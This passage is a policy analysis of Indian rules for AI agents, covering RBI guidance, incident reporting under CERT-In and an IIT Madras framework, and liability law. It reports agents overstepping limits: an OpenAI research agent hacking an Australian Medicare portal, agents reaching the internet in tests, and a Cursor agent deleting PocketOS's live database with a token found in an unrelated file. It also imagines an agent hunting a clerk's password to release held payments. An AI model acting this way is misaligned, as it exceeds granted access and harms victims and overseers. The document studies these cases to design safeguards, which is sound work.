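In June the RBI also told banks and other regulated entities to assess the gaps in their AI preparedness and prepare a dated action plan by the end of the month, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*. Each bank's board had to approve the assessment. Dutta adds that the work was to include AI-led adversarial testing, in which a bank uses AI to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses.

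A bank will find this harder to ignore than CERT-In's advice, because its supervisor can ask to see the plan and its directors have approved the assessment. The bank has to look for gaps and plan how to close them, but the requirement doesn't itself limit agents, so a board that underestimates the risk could still approve broad rights for one. The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* reports that the RBI's meetings with banks about their AI safeguards were similarly meant to gauge how prepared the banks were, and that the RBI was not issuing immediate compliance directions.

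The RBI appears to have worried mainly about attackers. Outlook Business' *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge* reports that, after surveying financial institutions, the RBI called AI-enabled attacks the most important near-term cyber threat to the banking system. The survey found that institutions were good at testing their critical systems for weaknesses but needed to improve staff training and awareness.

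On 3 December the RBI widened its approach with guidance on the risks of models in general, including AI models from outside suppliers. The guidance calls for a board-approved risk framework and independent validation of outside suppliers' models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). It would seem to cover an American model inside an Indian loan agent. The validator could test how the model behaves with Indian loan files, but would need the developer's cooperation to examine how it was trained.

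### Limits that companies set themselves

Many companies already closely limit what their agents may do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published on 13 September, cites a report by the Indian technology company Infosys and HfS Research on 500 companies worldwide. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 16% had deployed agents across the whole company. 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

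These figures weaken the case for a rule slightly, since companies with their own money at stake are evidently cautious without one. But the caution may not last. Infosys and HfS attribute it to a lack of governance, data access and accountability, as well as to security worries. A company that solves the practical problems, or thinks it has, may relax its limits before its security is ready. Only 16% of the companies said their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents.

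Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Business Standard that a kill switch should be the last line of defence. She thinks it is more important to contain the "blast radius", the damage that one wrong decision can do. A company can do this by using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. If the agent that reads invoices can't make payments, an attacker who deceives it still needs another way to take money.

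But narrow agents have to pass work to one another, and Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant warned in the same report that interactions between agents could trigger risky behaviour. If the paying agent accepts whatever the reading agent sends it, separating them achieves little. The company using the agents has to check what passes between them as well as what each can access.

Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering company QBurst, thinks most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. A weaker model is probably less able to get around a limit. But it may also make more ordinary mistakes, such as misreading invoices, so how much a company saves depends on how much it loses to those mistakes.

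### An invoicing agent and forged invoices

Dutta imagines five ways agents could go wrong in India, which he presents as stress tests, not predictions. In one, a bank's agent mistakes a real cash shortage for a settlement error and starts unwinding the bank's positions. In three others, an agent that balances the power grid acts on a false forecast, autonomous weapons misidentify a target, and a welfare agent freezes payments to legitimate pensioners. In the remaining one, an office lets an agent pay invoices.

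The same limit can suit one of these agents and not another. Human approval would work well for the welfare agent, which could flag a suspicious pension while payments continued. On a power grid, a small imbalance could become a blackout during the wait for approval, so automatic limits on how far the agent can change the load would be more useful.

The invoicing agent works at a global capability centre that handles a foreign client's accounts. The centre has a backlog and is under pressure to show returns on its AI spending, so it gives the agent write access to the client's payment system. An attacker breaks into the supplier portal, and a batch of invoices arrives with altered bank details. The agent pays them at three in the morning, as it was designed to, and a better-behaved model would do the same.

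Suppose, using invented numbers, that the night's batch has 1,000 invoices of ₹50,000 each, or ₹5 crore in all. Twenty of them, spread evenly through the batch, have forged bank details. Another ten come from honest suppliers that have changed banks. The agent pays one invoice every three seconds and finishes in 50 minutes, having sent ₹10 lakh to the thief.

| Limit | Forged invoices paid | Cost in speed |
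|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | None |
| Cap of ₹1 lakh on each payment | 20 | None |
| Cap of ₹1 crore a night | About 4 on the first night | 800 invoices wait |
| A clerk compares every payment with its invoice | Up to 20 | About 33 hours of work, at two minutes each |
| A clerk telephones the supplier about every changed account | None, if the calls work | 7.5 hours of work, at 15 minutes a call, and ten honest suppliers wait |
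| Logs that someone reads in the morning | 20 | None |
| Shutdown ten minutes after the start | About 4 | 800 invoices wait |

The cap on each payment doesn't block the forged invoices, because they are for ordinary amounts. The nightly cap only delays the other 16, which the agent will pay over the next four nights unless somebody notices the fraud.

Having a clerk approve every payment is the most time-consuming limit, taking up most of a week, and it may fail completely. The forged invoice came through the supplier's usual portal and matches the payment the agent has prepared, so a clerk who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Read-only rights have the same weakness if a clerk simply releases whatever the agent has prepared.

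The telephone call stops the loss because it brings in information that the attacker does not control. The clerk has to call a number already in the company's records, since the attacker can change the one on the invoice. The agent must not be able to edit those records. The portal should not update them automatically either, or the payment system will compare the forged details with themselves. With those precautions, the agent can still pay 970 of the 1,000 invoices that night, and the honest suppliers with new accounts may wait a day or two.

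A shutdown can help if software triggers it. In this example the centre normally has ten changed accounts in a batch this size, and that night it has thirty. A program that stops the run when the number passes fifteen would act before the first payment and prevent the whole loss. All 1,000 invoices would then wait until someone arrived in the morning. The program would miss a thief who altered only two or three invoices a night, but the telephone calls should still catch them.

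Some fraud would get past both. A fake supplier that the company approved months ago has no changed account to check, and neither does a genuine supplier that bills for goods it never delivered. Matching invoices against orders and delivery records would catch some of these cases. An attacker might also take over a supplier's telephone line, or deceive the clerk with a cloned voice.

If the centre has told it to clear the backlog, a persistent agent might also look for a clerk's password to release the thirty held payments. Dutta's scenario involves no such behaviour, but OpenAI's agents took more extreme steps in July with less reason. The hold therefore has to be in the payment system, and the agent should have no access to the credentials that lift it.

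Dutta cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 58% of India's capability centres were investing in agentic AI, but only 7% had a fully embedded cybersecurity centre of excellence. The figures suggest that many centres will depend on somebody else to notice a missing safeguard. Those without a fully embedded centre of excellence aren't necessarily unprotected, since some may rely on their parent companies' security teams.

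CERT-In's advice on agents does not oblige a centre like this to make the telephone calls, and the RBI addresses its advisories to banks and payment operators. The foreign client is in a stronger position because it can use its contract to require the calls and specify who bears the loss. It can also refuse to give the agent write access until the centre has shown that the hold works.

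## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

Companies can set better limits for their own agents if they know how other companies' agents have failed. Companies depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose, and Ravindran and Joshi want to make disclosure compulsory. By their account, OpenAI needed about two months and an announcement from Hugging Face to fully understand what its agents had done. They write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have had similar incidents.

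A reporting duty would probably have saved only a few days in July. The two companies connected their investigations four days after Hugging Face's announcement, so an office that received reports from both could not have matched them much sooner. A duty to report might have helped more in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. An official who read such a report could have asked whether the work should continue. But nobody knew then of any harm to outsiders, so a duty limited to harmful incidents would not have applied.

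### The framework from IIT Madras

In October 2025, Ravindran and Geetha Raju proposed compulsory incident reporting for high-risk systems in a discussion paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025). Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), where Raju is a senior policy analyst. A month later, the guidelines from Ravindran's committee only encouraged reporting.

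Raju and Ravindran interviewed experts and reviewed seven existing databases of AI incidents, none of which could require companies to report. Such databases depend largely on news articles and volunteers, so they would miss an intrusion that the victim never noticed.

The paper's main definitions are:

- An AI hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly cause harm. The harms are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of constitutional rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.
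- An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system does lead to harm, directly or indirectly. Here the list of harms is longer and includes unauthorised access, financial loss, damage to reputation, anxiety and "unforeseen behaviour".
- A serious AI incident causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

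The definitions include development, so they cover tests of unreleased models. Raju and Ravindran also define a near miss as an event that could have led to an incident, but a near miss in this sense is hard to tell apart from a hazard.

An independent ombudsman would run the scheme and audit its records. Sectors and regions would keep their own databases, and a national database could search and combine them. Sector regulators would punish the organisation responsible by fining it or ordering it to withdraw the system. The experts advised starting with a body that only collects reports and giving it regulatory powers later.

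The ombudsman's independence is doubtful. Raju and Ravindran place the scheme's governing board inside the IndiaAI Mission, and at one point suggest the IndiaAI Safety Institute as the body in charge. The mission exists to expand the AI industry, so an ombudsman there might have to publicise failures by companies the mission supports.

Developers, deployers and providers would have to report every incident involving a high-risk system, while reporting incidents involving other systems would be voluntary. Journalists, civil society groups and adult members of the public could also report, through a website or WhatsApp and in regional languages. Whistleblowers could go directly to the incident team. Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that India has no classification of high-risk systems, so compulsory reporting for them can't start until somebody writes one. They also recommend compulsory reporting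 by organisations that use AI in their daily operations, which would cover far more companies, but they don't explain how the two proposals fit together.

Each case would pass through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Software collects cases from news, court filings and other databases, and people notice others | None |
| Reporting | Someone submits a form, with evidence if they have it | 72 hours if the incident exposes personal data, otherwise open |
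| Assessment | An analyst checks the report and rates its severity and impact, and an editor removes names | None |
| Publication and notification | The case enters the database, and the team notifies the responsible organisation and its regulator | *N* days to acknowledge the report |
| Response | The responsible organisation posts an alert on its website, then reports what it has done | *M* days for the alert, *M* + *K* for the report |
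| Resolution | The incident team reviews the response and closes the case, or later reopens it | None |

Raju and Ravindran call for "rigid deadlines" but use letters as placeholders for most of them, with the numbers to be set according to severity. One deadline they do specify is 72 hours, which they chose to match the limit they cite for other breaches of personal data. Their example of a case that needs a rapid response is an American algorithm that denied elderly patients' insurance claims against their doctors' advice. They would give YouTube longer to change recommendations that promote harmful videos. Neither example gives much guidance on deadlines for an agent that has broken into a server, where a few hours could matter.

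The published entry would omit the names of the reporter and the responsible organisation to encourage candid reports. This would make the database less useful to a bank choosing a supplier, because the bank would learn that a model had misbehaved but not which one. Readers could still identify the organisation if it had to post an alert about the same incident on its own website.

### CERT-In's six-hour rule

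Reporting cyber incidents is already mandatory in India. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies, service providers, data centres and government organisations to report any of 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing it or hearing about it. They must also keep their system logs for 180 days and give them to CERT-In with the report or on demand.

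An AI agent's unauthorised action can count as a reportable incident. The list of such incidents includes "unauthorised access of IT systems/data", data breaches and data leaks, without requiring that the intruder be a person. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) define a cyber security incident as an adverse event that breaches an explicit or implicit security policy and results in, for example, unauthorised access or unauthorised changes to data. The definition does not require human intent. The only entry on the list that names AI covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so it concerns AI as the target.

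The bank's loan agent would therefore trigger the duty if it used an employee's password to open a tax record, but not if it unfairly refused Dalit applicants, because that breaches no security policy. If an agent deleted a database it had permission to change, lawyers could argue about whether the deletion was unauthorised. Raju and Ravindran want a separate scheme largely because CERT-In's rules don't cover harms such as discrimination.

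The FAQs narrow the six-hour limit to incidents that also meet a test of seriousness. These incidents include data breaches and leaks, severe attacks on public information infrastructure, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. The limit would apply if an agent copied business records, but it might not apply if an agent logged in once and only browsed the system.

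The penalty for failing to comply in 2022 was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 lakh, or both. CERT-In said it would use this power reasonably, when the failure was deliberate. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that the agency's November guidelines on AI audits also call for six-hour reporting and 180 days of logs. The guidelines' legal basis is unclear, so they add little certainty to a duty that most of these companies already have.

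The weakness of mandatory reporting is that the deadline runs from when somebody notices the incident. None of the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October advisory had detected the developers' agents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), so they had nothing to report until a developer told them. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, perhaps because it also counts the victims of criminals' agents.

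### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Documents tabled in parliament there show how news of the breach spread, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

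OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They started validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

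The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the government took nine days to pass the information on. A six-hour reporting limit for the developer would have removed almost all of the 29 days, a little under a third of the total, but would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach. A limit that starts with discovery also gives a developer a small reason not to look for breaches, so a reporting duty needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

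Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now has extra monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model reaches the internet improperly. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, which would make the government less dependent on the companies to notice and admit problems.

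On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly or face significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that a government review had recommended considering compulsory reports of "misaligned behavior" as well as cyber incidents. Reports of misaligned behavior matter because an agent can misbehave for weeks before it breaks into anything. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and the deadline for reporting incidents is not yet known.

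### A foreign agent in an Indian company's servers

Suppose a foreign developer is testing an unreleased model abroad. An agent finds a password in an Indian logistics company's public code, logs in to the company's servers and copies customer contracts. The developer and the company then take as long to react as OpenAI and Services Australia did.

| Day | What happens | CERT-In's directions | The CeRAI framework |
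|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent copies the contracts and nobody notices | No duty yet | No duty anyone could act on |
| 54 | The developer finds the intrusion in its records | The developer has six hours, if the directions bind it | Reporting is voluntary unless India has classed the model as high-risk |
| 83 | The developer emails the company | The company's six hours may start | No new duty |
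| 84 | The company reads the email | The company has six hours at the latest | The company may report but does not have to |

CERT-In's rule is surprisingly strong as written. Under its FAQs, the directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in cyber incidents, and whoever notices an incident must report it. On that reading, the developer has to report on day 54 and CERT-In can warn the company the same day, so the company could change the password 30 days earlier than it otherwise would. This reading would also mean that the developers in the October cases had a legal duty to tell CERT-In and were not just being helpful.

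But the FAQs state that they are not a legal document, and a developer's lawyers could argue that a test in California is outside CERT-In's jurisdiction. A foreign provider that serves users in India has to name a contact person, so CERT-In at least has a contact at the largest developers. A start-up abroad with no Indian customers may never have heard of the rule, and CERT-In could hardly punish it without help from its home government.

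The Indian company may be in a worse position than the developer. If its six hours to report start when the email arrives, it will have broken the rule before anyone reads the message. If they start when someone reads it, a company that rarely checks its inbox gains time. On day 84 the Indian company still has its logs from the day of the intrusion, but it may delete them after day 180. If the developer had taken seven months to find the intrusion, CERT-In might have had only the developer's account of what the agent took.

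Under Raju and Ravindran's scheme, the event counts as an AI incident because their definition includes unauthorised access, but the scheme might not require anyone to report it. The model is unreleased and nobody has deployed it in India, so it would be hard to class as a high-risk public system. The logistics company is neither the developer nor the deployer. If the developer volunteers a report, an analyst has to verify it using logs that only the developer holds. The incident team then sends its note to the responsible organisation, which already knows about the incident, and to the sector's regulator. The paper does not list the victim as a recipient, so the logistics company might have to learn from the regulator that someone has its contracts. The victim should be added to the list, which would be easy to do, because it has the most urgent use for the information.

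Suppose the agent finds the password but the developer stops it before it logs in. Nothing has happened to the company's systems, and CERT-In's FAQs say nobody has to report a vulnerability on its own. The developer might have to report if the agent had been probing a critical system, which is one of the 20 reportable types, but a logistics company's server may not be critical. Raju and Ravindran would call this case a hazard or a near miss, but they make reporting compulsory only for incidents. Under either scheme, the developer could keep quiet and leave the password in the public code, where another agent could find it.

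Reports of near misses like this are probably the most useful, because they arrive before any damage is done. India could require developers to report whenever an agent in a test gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if it reaches no one else. That rule would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in late May. It would also cover many incidents unrelated to India, and a foreign developer would ask why it should report a failure on its own computers to an agency in Delhi. The developer's home government is better placed to receive those reports and could pass on any that concern Indian systems. In Britain, where much AI research is done, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of compulsory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in regulation.

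Anonymous reporting could help with developers that ignore India. An engineer in California could tell an Indian ombudsman about an intrusion that the employer hadn't disclosed. India couldn't protect that engineer from dismissal, though, so it shouldn't count on many such reports.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

An office that receives too many reports will miss the important ones. Raju and Ravindran's definition of an incident makes this likely, because it includes misinformation and malfunctions, which chatbots produce all the time. If a bank's AI loan agent handled a million files a year and made a harmful mistake in one of every thousand, the bank would file 1,000 reports a year for that agent alone. At two hours each, reviewing them would take one analyst roughly a full working year.

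A severity threshold would reduce the number of reports, and regulators could accept the rest as a quarterly summary. But a threshold based only on harm would exclude cases like the Medicare breach. Albanese called its direct implications minor, but it showed that an agent asked to do research would hack a government server. A better rule would require prompt reports of serious harm and of any agent that enters a system without permission, however little it does there.

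Under-reporting can also mislead regulators. Raju and Ravindran give the example of an application used in ten regions, where people in only four or five report problems. A regulator might conclude that the other regions had no problems, but people there may not know that an AI system made the decision. Requiring the deployer to report problems would correct part of this bias, if the deployer looks for them in all ten regions.

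Mandatory reporting could weaken security if attackers learn from the reports. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that anyone could make the portal's server carry out instructions through its public interface, without an account or password. A criminal who read the email before the repair would have known where to attack. The linked databases that Raju and Ravindran propose would put such details in more places, each of which could leak. Their proposal would restrict access by role, which helps, but its publication deadlines apply whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw. The incident team could at first send technical details only to CERT-In and the victim, then publish a short account after the repair. It would also need a final date for publication, or a company could keep an embarrassing incident secret by delaying the repair.

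Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. A cautious lawyer might tell staff to describe an intrusion as a "vulnerability", or advise against reviewing old test runs. Raju and Ravindran try to reassure companies with anonymity and credit scores for a good response, but they also want regulators to identify who is liable and impose fines, so a company can't be sure which treatment its report will get. Raju and Ravindran cite the RBI's 2025 committee, which recommended reporting with "good-faith disclosure" for financial firms. A regulator could apply that idea by punishing concealment heavily and promising not to use a prompt and honest report as the basis for a fine, though the company would still be responsible for the harm itself.

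OpenAI's support for compulsory reporting in Australia suggests that large developers can tolerate the risk. It is weak evidence about other developers, because OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity and had much to gain from looking cooperative.

The shortage of people to handle reports may be the hardest problem. Services Australia had a security operations centre working around the clock, but left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half because it had gone to a public inbox. An Indian scheme would need a separate emergency channel for developers, with someone on duty who could contact the victim at night.

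Raju and Ravindran's plan requires full-time analysts, editors and managers, and part-time database engineers and communications staff. They suggest using AI to sort reports and detect fake evidence, which would save time, but someone would have to check its output for mistakes. CERT-In has a reporting line, legal powers and experience with intrusions, so it could start taking developers' reports about agents much sooner than the unfinished IndiaAI Safety Institute. CERT-In would need to hire people who can read an agent's very long records. Another office would still have to handle complaints about unfair loans or mistaken refusals of benefits, which are outside CERT-In's remit.

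## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Once it's clear what an agent did, someone still has to decide who should pay for the damage. Suppose the bank's loan agent uses an employee's password to open an applicant's tax record, then sends the record to the wrong person. Someone has to decide whether the bank or the model's developer breached a duty to the applicant, whether that breach caused her loss, who must compensate her, and whether a court or regulator should also punish anyone. The agent can't pay. Menezes (2026) points out in *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms* that AI has no legal personhood, so a court has to trace responsibility to a person or a company.

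Someone can owe compensation without deserving punishment. The RBI's 2025 FREE-AI committee (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI) wanted financial firms to remain liable for their customers' losses, but recommended lenient supervision for a firm that had proper safeguards and made a one-off mistake. It also observed that AI deployments "blur the lines of responsibility between various stakeholders", according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026), and warned that institutions could face legal trouble over credit approvals and investment outcomes. Under this approach, the bank compensates the customer and then has to work out how much it can recover from its suppliers.

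MeitY's committee wanted responsibility to depend on function and risk, which JSA (2025) summarises as a "graded liability system", but the committee did not set the grades.

### The Consumer Protection Act

Ravindran and three CeRAI colleagues have since examined one of the existing laws his committee relied on, the Consumer Protection Act 2019. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), they ask whether the Act covers harm from AI and whether it divides liability proportionately among the companies involved.

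The Act was the first in India to codify product liability, the duty to compensate a consumer for harm from a defective product or deficient service. It sets separate grounds of liability for three kinds of responsible party. The last column shows where Kumar and colleagues think the companies behind an AI system might fit.

| Party in the Act | Main grounds of liability | Possible AI equivalent |
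|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A defect in manufacture or design, a broken express warranty, or inadequate instructions or warnings | Data providers and model developers |
| Seller | Substantial control over design or testing, a change to the product that caused the harm, or a manufacturer that an Indian order can't reach | Companies that fine-tune a model for a particular use |
| Service provider | A faulty or deficient service, negligence, withheld information, or inadequate instructions or warnings | Deployers that use a model to serve customers |

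A company can fall into two rows if, for example, it fine-tunes a model and also runs the service. The user is usually the one with the claim, but a seller can defend itself by showing that someone misused or altered the product.

The ground about unreachable manufacturers could matter a great deal in India. If an Indian start-up fine-tunes and sells an American model, and an Indian order cannot be enforced against the American developer, the consumer may be able to claim compensation from the start-up instead.

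Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Act technically seems to cover everyone in the AI chain. They consider its definitions of harm and deficiency technology-neutral and wide enough for AI. Harm includes death, injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and the distress that comes with them. But the definition excludes commercial or economic loss, and the Act does not cover free services. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice from a paid chatbot may therefore have a product liability claim, while a user of the free version may have none.

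A consumer who has only lost money can instead complain of a deficient service. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that misinforms a customer about a refund policy. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and the passenger had saved the wrong answer.

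### Proof of causation, and the absence of cases

Causation is much harder to prove when the system is one of several influences. Kumar and colleagues ask how anyone could establish that a chatbot's replies led a person to harm themselves or others. They also think AI failures often come from the system's general design, so there may be no broken part to find.

Even good evidence of bias may not win an individual case. In the earlier example, a loan agent approves 70% of applicants from one group and 65% from another. If the groups are equally creditworthy and the bias only turns approvals into refusals, it accounts for five of the 35 refusals per 100 applicants in the second group. The chance that bias caused a particular refusal is therefore 5/35, or about 14%. An Indian civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 35 applicants would lose if they relied on that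 figure alone, even though the bank had wrongly refused five of them.

A refused applicant would have a stronger case with evidence about her own file. If the agent consistently refuses the file under her surname and approves it under another, she has strong evidence that her surname caused the refusal. But only the bank can run that test on the version of the agent that refused her, unless a court or regulator orders the bank to give someone else access.

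Kumar and colleagues look to the United States for a way to judge a product's design. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health through social media she had used compulsively as a child. Her lawyers argued that the companies designed features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations to maximise engagement. The jury awarded $6 million and held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%, ThePrint reports. So a jury can divide blame between technology companies when it has evidence about their designs, but the case is a loose guide to Indian law, which Kumar and colleagues say tends to focus on how companies sell a product and whether it performs as agreed.

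India's Central Consumer Protection Authority can sometimes act before harm occurs, so that no consumer has to prove what caused a particular loss. It has banned certain "dark patterns", design tricks that steer consumers into choices they would not otherwise make, and it recently acted against misleading advertisements and default settings. Kumar and colleagues suggest revisiting those rules for AI.

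Despite these problems, they write that, for consumer-facing systems, the Act "seems adequate to handle AI-related cases" because its definitions are broad. That is a good reason to think a consumer forum would accept an AI case, but it is little help in judging whether the consumer could win. They call for AIGEG, the government's expert committee and the consumer authority to study the gaps.

As of August 2026, Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts. They suggest this is because enforcement bodies lack technical capacity and consumers don't know their rights. They contrast this with the frequent lawsuits over personality rights, which let people control the use of their name, image or voice. Those claimants are often celebrities who can afford lawyers, so legal costs may be another reason. Consumer claims may also be too hard to prove. Kumar and colleagues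 want the IndiaAI Safety Institute to train consumer forums, but training alone would not get a claimant the bank's logs.

### The Data Security Council's guide for agents

Businesses will bear many of the losses that agents cause, and they have to work out among themselves who is liable. On 30 October 2026 the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a body set up by Nasscom, released a guide for them. It applies established legal doctrines to agents and proposes no new standards. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "live discussion paper", which DSCI plans to update with industry comments. Companies are already subject to these doctrines, but courts do not have to follow DSCI's interpretation of them.

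DSCI spreads responsibility across user organisations, service providers and integrators, product companies and start-ups, tool and framework providers, cloud providers, and model providers. According to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026), DSCI calls it "legally flawed" to choose between holding the user organisation or one upstream supplier responsible, because several parties may have contributed to the harm.

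DSCI thinks the division of liability depends heavily on who hosts and controls the system. If an Indian company uses an agent on a supplier's servers, several companies may share liability. If it runs the model on its own servers and controls the agent's decisions, DSCI expects it to be mainly responsible for both the model and the decisions. A bank that gains independence by running an open-weight model may therefore have nobody to share liability with when the agent makes a mistake.

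The press accounts do not say which legal doctrines DSCI had in mind. Contract, negligence and consumer law are obvious candidates, as is agency, the law on when one person's acts bind another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, a principal is bound by what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. An agent in this legal sense is a person, so a court could apply the rule to software only by analogy. The book compares the problem with *State Bank of India v. Shyama Devi*, a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the bank was not liable for an employee's fraud because he had acted outside the course of his employment. For software, a court might ask whether the agent acted within the scope it was configured to have.

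The answer would depend on what counts as configuration. The bank instructed its loan agent to assess loans, but it also gave the agent an account that could open a folder of passwords. If the instructions define the agent's scope, the bank can argue that stealing a password was outside it. If access defines the scope, the bank is responsible and has a reason to restrict the account. Defining scope by access seems better, because instructions are easy to write and the agent may ignore them.

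A company may also blame the person who approved the agent's action. *Data Governance* uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human reviewer who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. An example is a clerk who approves a forged invoice because it matches the payment the agent prepared. A fair inquiry would first establish what the clerk could see on the screen.

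### The PocketOS deletion under Indian law

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that provides booking software to car rental firms. The next day, the founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). During a routine task in a test environment, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

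To do so, it used an access token, a kind of digital key, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know the token could also delete live data. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the database was gone in nine seconds, along with the backups PocketOS could see. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

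Railway recovered the data that Sunday. Its chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Kumar and colleagues cite the case but don't mention the recovery. Because the data was recovered, PocketOS could claim for the disruption but not for permanent data loss.

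Crane blames Cursor for not enforcing its own safety rules, and Railway for the powerful token, the missing confirmation and the backups stored with the original. Railway concedes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. He says narrower tokens were available but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletion commands sent by software.

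The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event, so the statement is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The record of commands is much better evidence. The statement is also not an admission by Cursor or Anthropic.

Suppose PocketOS were based in Pune and the disruption had cost it ₹40 lakh, an invented figure, in staff time, refunds and lost customers.

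A consumer claim would fail at the first step because the Act excludes anyone who obtains a service for a commercial purpose. In *Poly Medicure v. Brillio Technologies* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a company buying software to automate its export and import paperwork was not a consumer. Kumar and colleagues list a coding agent wiping a database among the harms that the Act may cover, but the company that owned the database probably couldn't bring a claim under it. The rental firms would have the same difficulty. A traveller who had paid for a car and found no booking could complain of a deficient service, but mainly against the rental firm, which had no control over the agent.

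The rental firm could then bring a claim under its contract with PocketOS, and PocketOS under its contracts with Railway and Cursor. Under the Contract Act, a party can recover losses that naturally follow from a breach, or that both sides knew were likely. PocketOS would first have to show that Railway or Cursor had broken a promise. According to Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, the guardrails "can stop" commands that might destroy a live system, which is weaker than a promise that they will.

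If PocketOS could show a breach of contract, the contract would probably limit its damages. Mondaq's *Commercial AI deployments* describes caps linked to subscription fees as standard. If PocketOS paid Railway ₹20,000 a month and the contract capped claims at a year's fees, it could recover at most ₹2.4 lakh, or 6% of its loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) notes that many agreements make the customer responsible for compliance with the law, even though the supplier largely controls how an agent behaves. If PocketOS used Claude only through Cursor, it might have no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

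A negligence claim does not require a contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the damage. Railway is the most promising defendant, because it already offered delayed deletion on its dashboard and could evidently have added it elsewhere. But the loss might also not have happened if the agent had asked for help, if PocketOS had not left the token in a file, or if the token had had fewer permissions. PocketOS also kept no separate backup. Each company could point to the others' actions, and a court would have to apportion the blame.

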